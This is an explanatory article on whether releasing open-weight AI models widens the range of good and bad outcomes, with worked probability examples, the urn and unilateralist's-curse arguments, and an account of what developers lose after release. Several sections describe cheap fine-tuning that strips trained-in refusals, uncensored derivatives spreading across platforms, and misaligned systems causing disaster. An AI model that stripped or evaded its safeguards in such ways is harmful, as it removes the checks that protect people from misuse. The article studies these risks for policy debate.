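# Does open-source AI widen the range of outcomes? The high-variance argument and its critics

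## What is an open AI model, and what does "high variance" mean here?

An open AI model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change. Since 2019, companies, governments and researchers have argued over whether the most capable models should be released this way. Some opponents call open release a "high-variance" choice, meaning that it makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. They argue that many more people can build on the technology, but criminals and careless users get it too, and nobody can take it back. Defenders reply that open models speed up safety research, help people defend against attacks, and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* counts open models as good because users can truly own them, and as bad because no gatekeeper can keep them from criminals.

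### What a developer publishes

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

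*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of material that a developer could publish: datasets, code and weights. An open-weight model comes with the weights and perhaps nothing else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) likewise counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if its data and code are not and its licence forbids some uses. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and training code.

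Most models called "open source" are open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI, and its definition requires developers to describe their training data in detail. When the software foundation Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none met that requirement. Fully open models do exist. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The difference matters a lot to scientists, because a researcher with only the weights can run, probe and modify a model but cannot trace a bias back to the data that produced it. It matters much less for misuse, because criminals don't need the training data.

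With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer's own service. There are several steps between a closed model and a fully open one, and the upper end of the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) has four:

- modular API access, where outsiders can adjust or build on parts of the model, but only through the developer's interface
- gated download, where the developer chooses who may have the weights
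- non-gated download, where anyone may have them
- fully open access

Gated download, which limits access to a model's weights to approved users, has proved hard to enforce. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them within about a week. Kapoor and colleagues cite the leak when they argue that limits on who may use a downloadable model are so hard to enforce that the weights may in effect be public.

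A developer can turn a closed model into an open one at any time by publishing its weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available to customers of its own service on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. The American company Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small as a closed model in early November and promised to release the weights later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Once the weights have been published, the developer cannot make the model closed again, because it has no way to recall the copies.

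Someone who is free to download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes this point about researchers who lack the computing power for a large open-weight model. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use such a model rent it from a hosting company. Unlike the original developer, that company can see which model its customers are running.

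### Post-training and safeguards

Developers first train a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. This is the longest stage. Any later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long problems or refuse certain requests. Post-training can change a model considerably. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power. On one of the company's internal tests of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

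Outsiders can post-train an open-weight model too, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on examples they choose. The resulting model is called a derivative. A hospital might make one to handle its records, and someone else might make one that no longer refuses any request.

Safeguards against harmful use can be trained into the model or belong to the service that runs it, and this distinction matters throughout the dispute. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or keep dangerous material out of its training data. Moonshot did the latter with K3.1 Pro, removing data about hacking before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A service can filter requests and answers, have staff look for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. Basdevant and colleagues treat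 safety measures as an attribute of the whole system more than of the model inside it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, they include the safeguards trained into the model, though people who fine-tune it can weaken or remove those safeguards. Any safeguards the developer runs separately, as part of its own service, are missing from the release. A company that hosts the model may add its own filters, but someone running a private copy can leave them out.

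### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The dispute goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics accused OpenAI of hype and of withholding what researchers needed to study the danger. OpenAI released increasingly large versions over the year, then the full 1.5-billion-weight model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020, it kept the much larger GPT-3 closed. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online, set out to build an open equivalent and released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J that June.

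Volunteers could not afford much larger models, and big companies took the lead. After the LLaMA leak, Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone who accepted its licence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned at length before answering and performed nearly as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI sold at the time. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested how well the models resisted tampering before it released them.

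Open-weight models ranked near the top of general rankings in 2026. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), became the first Chinese model to place in the global top three on a major benchmark, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17. Three days later it had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) wrote in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, when K3 ranked third in the world on independent tester Artificial Analysis's index, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That ranking was reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, but the index is not Chinese.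 Z.ai has since put *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under its own licence.

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the closed models. The leading American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on December 1. Amazon compared the two on twelve tests. K3.1 Pro won eight of the nine public tests, while Ergo won all three that Amazon built and keeps private, so the ranking depends somewhat on who wrote the tests. The comparison also includes GLM-5.3, Inkling 2 Small, Mistral Large 4 from France and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

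Chinese developers are further ahead in use than in test scores. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Mozilla found that eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

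### Variance and tail risk

In statistics, variance is the average squared distance between the possible outcomes and their average, with likelier outcomes given more weight. In symbols, Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²], where X is the outcome, μ is its average and E means "the average of".

Suppose we score how well things turn out from 0 to 100, where 0 is a disaster. A sure 50 has an average of 50 and a variance of zero. An even chance of 0 or 100 has the same average, but each outcome is 50 points away from it, so the variance is 50², or 2,500. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either option, but someone who could not survive a 0 has a strong reason to prefer the sure 50.

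Tail risk is the chance of outcomes far worse than the average. If "far worse" means below 10, the sure 50 has no tail risk and the coin toss has a tail risk of one half. Variance and tail risk rise together in that example, but they don't have to, as two more gambles show.

| Gamble | Average | Variance | Chance of a result below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Even chance of 0 or 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% |
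| 99% chance of 50.5, 1% chance of 0.5 | 50 | 24.75 | 1% |
| 99% chance of 49.5, 1% chance of 99.5 | 50 | 24.75 | 0% |

Two gambles can have the same variance even if only one of them can end in disaster, because variance measures how far outcomes spread from the average, whether they are better or worse. Someone who fears that open models will lead to an engineered pandemic is therefore making a claim about tail risk. Calling open release "high-variance" means claiming that unusually good outcomes become more likely too.

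### Three claims under one name

People use the phrase "high variance" loosely, and the argument seems to have no founding text. Parts of it come from writers with different purposes, some of whom favour open models. The phrase covers at least three separate claims.

One concerns variety of use. After a single release, thousands of people do very different things with the same model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, describe users fine-tuning one set of weights for healthcare, finance or unregulated personal projects, under different laws and with different oversight. Hardly anyone disputes this, but these are differences within one world, and their combined effect can still be quite predictable. Drivers vary widely in skill and sobriety, yet in most years the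 number of road deaths in a large country changes by only a few per cent. Kapoor and colleagues list variety among the benefits of open models, because when everyone depends on the same model, everyone is exposed to the same failure.

A stronger claim is that open release increases variance in the proper sense, spreading the world's possible futures further apart so that both the best and the worst become more extreme or more likely. The closest to an official statement of this claim comes from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and studied open models in 2024. It argued in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that openness lets more people find new uses for a technology, so open models will probably increase both the benefits and the risks of AI. But increasing both doesn't necessarily widen the spread.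 If a release added ten points of benefit and ten points of harm to every possible future, the two would cancel out and the futures would be no further apart. The spread widens only if the benefit occurs mainly in some futures and the harm mainly in others, or if the size of either is uncertain.

The remaining claim is that the effects of an open release are harder to forecast. NTIA made this claim too, and more firmly, finding that models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open ones added more risk than benefit. But an outcome can be hard to forecast even when it is already determined. If a sealed envelope contains either a 0 or a 100, a forecaster can do no better than even odds, just as with a coin toss, but can learn the answer by opening the envelope. No amount of study will reveal the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. Testing for longer before release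 will teach a developer most of what it needs to know if open models are like the envelope. If they are like the coin, testing will at best reveal the odds, and the developer will still have to decide whether to accept them.

The evidence is strongest for variety of use. The case against release, however, requires a wider range of possible futures, with more of them ending badly. Whether varied use leads to this depends on how the separate uses combine.

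## Do more developers and users mean a wider spread of outcomes?

The effects of many separate projects may average out, or a single disaster may outweigh all the rest. People who fear such a disaster often argue that if every attempt to build or alter a powerful model carries some chance of catastrophe, more attempts make at least one catastrophe more likely. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

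### The urn argument

One version of the argument comes from an online debate about Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's best guess, with little confidence, was that a merger would do more harm than good because a single project would have too much power.

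A commenter objected that the note had missed an argument, which compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of possible AI systems. Some are aligned, which means they do what people want, and others are misaligned. Each project draws once, so more projects make it more likely that somebody draws a misaligned system. The commenter thought a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, since people are easy to kill and extort. On this view, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would add little safety. The commenter wanted a tightly controlled process in which developers draw rarely, inspect each system, and use the aligned ones to improve the odds before drawing again.

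That debate was about building AGI, but the argument also applies to publishing weights. People who could never train a large model from scratch can make derivatives of a published one, and each derivative may behave differently. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal had already worried that a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe version. Bergal thought this more likely if safe systems were much harder to build, if progress depended more on software than on computing power, and if organisations kept secrets badly. An open release makes the weights public. Computing power still limits who can train a large model, but fine-tuning takes far less of it.

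The urn comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each ball is an invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and coordinating states. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

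### What repeated draws do to the odds

Call the chance of disaster on one draw p. The chance that one draw goes safely is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them go safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The commenter used a 5% risk of misalignment as an example. At that rate the chance of at least one disaster is 5% for one draw, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. The table also gives the average and variance of a score that is 0 if any draw ends in disaster and 100 if none does.

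| Independent draws, each with a 5% risk (illustration) | Chance of at least one disaster | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 475 |
| 5 | 23% | 77 | 1,750 |
| 14 | 51% | 49 | 2,498 |
| 20 | 64% | 36 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6 | 59 |

As the number of draws increases, variance rises until disaster is about as likely as not, then falls. By the hundredth draw, disaster is almost certain and variance is low, so variance can hardly be the reason to object to that draw.

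Variance does rise between one draw and five, but even there "high variance" describes the problem poorly. The average falls by 18 points while the best possible score stays at 100, so the extra draws improve nothing. As the commenter presented it, the urn argument is therefore mostly a claim that more projects make the average outcome worse, which is a stronger objection than a wider spread would be.

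The table assumes that everyone knows the odds, but nobody does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn is harmless, and otherwise each draw carries a 10% risk. A single draw still carries a 5% risk overall. Twenty draws now carry a 44% risk instead of 64%, and the risk can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the urn contains no bad ball. Variance rises towards 2,500 and does not fall again. More draws do widen the spread of outcomes in this case, because they make people more likely to find a bad ball if there is one. But this is the same situation as the sealed envelope, and safety research might reveal what the urn contains before the draws do.

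Training a leading model from scratch costs so much that the number of developers will probably stay small. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out, in an appendix to the version posted on the forum LessWrong, that rising costs push towards fewer projects but not necessarily to one, since a second developer can still enter profitably if revenues are more than double the costs. The cost of training from scratch does not limit the number of derivative models or users in the same way.

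### From projects to users

Bostrom's main example of a black ball is a single imagined discovery that would have let anyone make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The danger would have depended on how many people could use the discovery and what they wanted. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and can't be deterred.

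If one person in a million belonged to the residual, a tool available to ten million people would reach ten of them on average, and the chance that it reached none would be about 1 in 22,000. At that scale, adding users hardly changes the chance that somebody will try to do terrible harm. It remains uncertain whether the tool is powerful enough for them to succeed, and the answer is much the same for every user.

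Bostrom also argues that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a newly discovered black ball would need one malicious user or ten thousand to devastate civilisation, and each power of ten in that range seems about equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people reduces it by less than a third of a power of ten. By the same reasoning, doubling the users of a model that is already public should add little risk. Going from a hundred vetted users to ten million multiplies access by 100,000, or about seventeen doublings, so the decision to publish matters far more than later growth in downloads.

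For most misuse, however, the total damage matters more than the worst single case. If each of a million users independently had a 1% chance of running a scam, the number of scammers would usually be within about 200 of 10,000. That could mean a lot of fraud, but police and banks could plan for it.

### Can one good project save the rest?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought note, replied to the urn argument that one good project might save everyone, just as one bad project might ruin things for everyone. A good project could find a method of aligning powerful AI and share it. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power, which would alarm the other developers and their governments. Or it could show that a careful company can compete, which would remove its rivals' excuse for being less careful.

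The earlier arithmetic for disaster also applies to success. If five independent projects each have a 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. A single project with the same chance of success has a 60% chance of failing.

The commenter doubted that success would spread so easily, because companies would have to give valuable secrets to competitors. The commenter had seen companies share little safety research that was useful in products. Evidence of danger might help mainly by persuading a government to stop the other projects, which would also centralise development. The commenter thought a shared alignment method had about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, compared with 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for a good example of responsible practice. Davidson replied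 that a successful project could do a lot without giving away its method, for instance by using its own aligned AI to examine other companies' systems.

Open models slightly weaken the objection about secrecy. A developer that publishes an aligned model gives everyone the model, though perhaps not the method that produced it. But people can fine-tune the alignment away, so some copies may not stay aligned.

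Suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 55% chance of doing neither. With one project, the risk of disaster is 5%. With five, there is a 23% chance that at least one causes a disaster, but in most of those cases another succeeds. The overall risk therefore ranges from 2.7%, if a success always prevents or contains the disaster, to 23%, if it never does. Five projects are as safe as one if a success prevents or contains another project's disaster about 89% of the time.

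That is a high success rate to expect of any rescue, although the break-even rate would be lower if a lone project were riskier than each of the five. How often a rescue would work depends on the offense-defense balance. Davidson thought that one good project would far outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The later comments expressed more worry about racing, and one defender of multiple projects concluded that two were probably better than one, and also better than six.

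### The average, the worst and the best

The commenter and Davidson could agree on the likely effects of every project and still disagree on the likely outcome for the world, because they differ over which project decides it. Suppose each project's effect is given a score, drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of the variance, which is on the same scale as the scores). Averaging n draws divides the variance by n, while the expected gap between the best and worst draws grows as n increases.

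| Independent projects (illustration) | Standard deviation of their average | Expected worst | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 38 | 62 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 31 | 69 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 25 | 75 |

Many ordinary effects of AI depend on the average result across users. If a thousand companies adapt open models for office work, the economy gets roughly the sum of what they achieve, and one company's failure doesn't hurt the others. More participants make that kind of outcome more predictable. An engineered pandemic is different, because a single release can harm people everywhere. Similarly, when anyone may copy a vaccine design, the benefit depends on the best design rather than the average one.

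Security also depends on the worst performer. One commenter on the LessWrong version argued that several AGI projects would together be only as secure as the weakest. Another participant in the debate supposed that a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single central project, but only a 33% chance against each of three separate ones, because the effort is split. The hacker would still have a 70% chance of getting at least one model. The LLaMA leak, for example, took only one leaker.

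More projects don't necessarily make the outcome more variable, even when the worst draw determines it. With twenty projects in the table's example, the expected outcome drops from 50 to 31, but its standard deviation also drops, from 10 to about 5, so the outcome is worse but more predictable. If the best draw determines the outcome, the expected outcome rises instead, and the standard deviation still drops.

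The spread widens when either extreme could win and nobody knows which. If a coin toss decides whether the best or the worst of the twenty projects prevails, the average stays at 50, but the standard deviation nearly doubles, to about 19, because the outcome is now near 31 or near 69. The high-variance claim in its full sense therefore requires that one project can dominate all the others, and that there is real doubt about whether a rescue would beat an attack. If someone is sure which would win, their argument is about the average outcome rather than the spread.

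### The unilateralist's curse

The projects discussed so far were separate gambles. A different problem arises when several developers face the same decision, such as whether to publish models with about the same dangerous ability. Even if all of them want what is best for the world, they may judge the consequences differently, and the ability becomes public if any one of them publishes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the problem its name and a simple model. An action has a true value V, positive if it helps the world and negative if it harms it. Each of N actors sees V plus a random error, and acts if the resulting estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is less than x. When V is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does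 so with probability

1 − F(−V)^N

Let the true value of a release be −1, and let developers' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer publishes only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate is correct, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone publishes, and it tends to be too high.

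Small groups are much less likely than large ones to publish a very bad idea. If the true value is −3 and the errors are the same size as before, the chance that at least one of five actors publishes is under 1%, but with a thousand actors it is 74%.

Bostrom and colleagues describe how Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported one or two dozen European rabbits in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and devastated large areas of farmland. In another of their examples, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were wrong to publish.

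The curse and the urn lead to similar formulas, but in the urn p is the chance that a project goes wrong, while in the curse it is the chance that a developer misjudges a release. Perfect judgement would eliminate the curse, because nobody would publish something they knew to be harmful. The urn's risk would remain if every developer knew the odds and decided that a 5% chance of failure was worth taking. Each new draw from the urn also adds risk, whereas once one developer has published a dangerous model, a second release of an equivalent model may change very little.

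The strength of the curse depends on how much people disagree, and they disagree widely about AI. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares those answers with AI models' answers to the same question, where the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Not all of the researchers' disagreement is error, and a view about AI in general isn't a view about one release. Still, with so wide a range, any sizeable group of developers will probably include someone who sees little to fear.

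Because the models give similar advice, developers who came to rely on it when deciding whether to publish would make more similar errors. In the example above, if all five developers made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one would publish would fall from 58% to 16%. But whenever the shared advice was too optimistic, all five would publish, and none would disagree and warn the others.

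An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if actions are as likely to be good as bad beforehand, two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54 before acting, and four should require about 1. Four developers who followed this rule would make the −1 release 9% of the time instead of 50%. But if the release were good, with a true value of +1, all four would hold back 6% of the time, compared with almost never under the naive rule.

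A majority vote also does well, wrongly approving the release only 3% of the time in the five-developer example. In 1974 a large group of American biologists used a collective process of this sort when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could settle its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. AI developers would find it harder to do what the biologists did, because the leading open-weight developers alone are spread over three continents, and a vote would have little effect on a developer that never agreed to abide by it.

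Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can veto an action. If releasing a model required everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member would decide, and useful models would be withheld too often. They also consider the objection that a lot of progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, if he had first polled the colleagues who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too hostile to independent action, so the curse sometimes pushed them closer to the right level of it. Supporters of open models can fairly argue that large companies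 today also lean too far towards secrecy. That would make the curse a weaker reason to withhold models, but it would still be a reason.

### Are the draws independent?

All of these formulas treat projects as separate, but they often aren't. Bostrom suggests picturing elastic bands between some of the balls in the urn, so that pulling one out drags others with it. He also suggests picturing a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once.

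Derivatives are the clearest case. A thousand fine-tuned copies of Kimi K3 start from the same weights, so if Moonshot's training left a hidden flaw, many of the copies will probably have it. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the base model has a disastrous flaw that every derivative inherits, and each maker independently has a 2% chance of adding one. Any single derivative then has about a 5% chance of a disastrous flaw, as before. But the chance that at least one of twenty derivatives has such a flaw is 35%, compared with 64% for twenty unrelated models.

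Sharing therefore lowers the chance that something goes wrong somewhere, but when the common part fails, everything fails together. It also undoes much of the safety of averages. If n projects are all correlated with one another to the degree ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ² is the variance of a single project, and ρ is 0 for independent projects and 1 for projects that always move together. With a standard deviation of 10 and ρ at one half, the average of any number of projects keeps a standard deviation of at least 7.1. If they were independent, it would shrink towards zero. Many derivatives of one popular open model could leave the world with a wider spread than fewer models from unrelated developers. The same is true when everybody depends on one closed model, so this is an argument for variety at least as much as an argument against openness.

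Projects also react to each other. A frightening but survivable accident at one company might persuade the rest to be careful. If the first of five projects has a 5% risk, and a warning from it cuts the risk at each of the other four from 5% to 1%, the overall risk is 9% instead of 23%. But an incident can also raise the risk. Bostrom notes that after one attack with an easily made bomb, the idea would be on everyone's mind, and more people might try it.

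Competition changes the risk of each project as well as the number of projects. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. Adding teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If competition raised each of five projects' risk from 5% to 8%, the combined risk would rise from 23% to 34%. Forethought points out that companies may also compete to look responsible or to find faults in each other's systems. Five projects at 1% each together carry about the same risk as one at 5%, so a strong enough race towards safety could cancel the risk added by the extra projects. The commenter had seen no such race at the time of the debate.

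Finally, a release may not add as many new actors as its download count suggests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that holding back a model delays only the people who have no other route to a similar ability. In the paper's mathematical model, people find substitutes at random times, and some groups typically find them faster than others. Suppose one group takes three months on average and another takes two years. After six months, 86% of the faster group would have found a substitute without the release, compared with 22% of the slower group. At that point, the release makes a difference only to the remaining 14% of the first group and 78% of the second. If well-funded attackers are the fast group and small hospitals are the slow one, withholding mainly holds back the hospitals. But publishing mainly helps people who want to cause harm if the slow group consists of amateurs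 with that aim. Commey finds that the best release policy depends on the assumptions, so an estimate of how many people download a model is of little use without an estimate of who they are and what they could already do.

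## What changes once a model's weights are public?

A developer that misjudges who will use its closed model can still correct the mistake. It can monitor customers' requests, block some customers, update its safeguards or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists these four powers and notes that a developer has none of them over downloaded weights.

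### Four powers that end at release

A company that runs its own service can notice a customer who asks for hundreds of phishing emails, but not someone who does the same on a private copy. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace an incident to its source, and that people can strip out any hidden marks that identify a model's text or images as AI-made. Harmless uses are just as hard to see. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that nobody has a full picture of how people use open-weight models, because the models run on users' own computers and don't need the internet. This leaves little evidence about either the best or the worst uses, and the high-variance argument makes claims about both. Monitoring a closed model has limits too, since the company sees the requests but often not what customers do with the answers.

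Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control who uses it by closing accounts or refusing customers. It can only attach a licence that forbids some uses, and people often ignore licences. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied 52 web applications built on open models that lack safeguards, and found that the application makers were breaking the licence terms of at least a quarter of those models. Terms also get lost as people modify and republish a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive as models are modified, sometimes in conflict with the original terms.

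The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the fix reaches only the people who adopt it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has a good reason to keep the old version. A flaw in an open base model can therefore last for years in some of the many models derived from it.

Withdrawing a published model is harder still. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked models that people had modified to remove their trained-in refusals. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 of these to Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which take up less memory. Most of the people who made the copies had not made the originals. One account that had published 936 copies later disappeared from the site, but the models survived in other people's copies. Lin and colleagues found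 that a third of the unrestricted models they identified had spread to five other platforms. If each of ten public copies independently had a 90% chance of being taken down, the chance of removing all ten would be only 35%, and any copies on private hard disks would remain.

The power to withdraw a model affects both the average outcome and the spread. Suppose a new model is equally likely to make things better or worse by 2 points a month, and people use it for two years. If nobody can withdraw it, the result is +48 or −48, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 48. If the developer can withdraw a harmful model after three months, the result is +48 or −6. The average rises to 21 and the standard deviation falls to 27, because withdrawal prevents most of the harm without reducing the benefit.

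That example assumes that the developer notices the harm, is willing to act on it, and never withdraws a good model. But companies do retire models that customers still depend on. A hospital that has built its records system around an open-weight model can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws it. Some users therefore choose open-weight models partly because their release can't be reversed.

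### Which safeguards survive?

Filters outside the model are the easiest safeguards to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, calls them trivial to disable in an open-weight model. Even so, Tse and colleagues think that a filter supplied with the weights can prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

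A released model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but people with modest resources can remove them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, using 2024 technology. It also cites evidence that the altered models lose little of their ability at ordinary tasks. Once one person publishes an altered model, everyone else can download it without repeating the work.

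Teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never learned is harder than recovering knowledge that was only hidden. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, and better than trying to make a finished model forget. Trying to make a model forget often hides the knowledge without removing it. But filtering doesn't help much if a user can find the missing information elsewhere and give it to the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the safeguards for open-weight models as still immature.

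The durability of safeguards is also difficult to measure. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, so estimates of the risk that remains after an open release are less certain than the same estimates for a closed model. A developer that overestimates its safeguards on a closed service can add more later, but it can't change copies of published weights that people have already downloaded, so it needs an accurate estimate before it releases them.

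### Abilities that come later

A model can become more dangerous after its weights are released, because people can keep training it. The clearest evidence comes from Z.ai, which had already published the weights of GLM-5.2 when it announced a successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 2026. According to Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3, the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. Those gains included hacking skills, which improved faster than Z.ai expected, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws.

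Z.ai delayed releasing its new model's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay could not affect GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 had much of what Z.ai started from when it built the new model, and could try to train similar skills into it without asking Z.ai or telling anyone.

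Improving published weights as much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 would take a lot of money and skill. Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes a substantial increase in post-training. Z.ai also had its own training data and knew the model better than any outsider could. GLM-5.3 shows that published weights can have a lot of room for improvement, but not that a criminal group, or even a good university laboratory, could have made the same gains.

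Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do with further training. Such groups may be rare, but they can publish the models they fine-tune, and people who could never fine-tune a large model themselves can download them. Before release, a developer can imitate a hostile group by training the model for harmful tasks and measuring the result, but only with the training techniques and data it has at the time. This part of the risk is largely undetermined at release, rather than fixed but unknown, because it depends on work that nobody has done yet.

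Later training can also make a model more useful. The post-training that improved GLM-5.3's hacking also improved its programming, and defenders can use both skills. Closed models improve this way too, but their developer can test each new version before releasing it. When outsiders improve published weights, nobody has to test the result. Open release could plausibly make both the best and the worst outcomes more extreme in this way.

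### How much do derivatives differ?

Derivatives offer the most direct evidence on how far outcomes spread within one release. They are numerous, but many hardly differ from the original. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM language model that had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tuned and thirteen were compressed copies, which usually behave much like the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) looks at downloads instead, and attributes 7% of them to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

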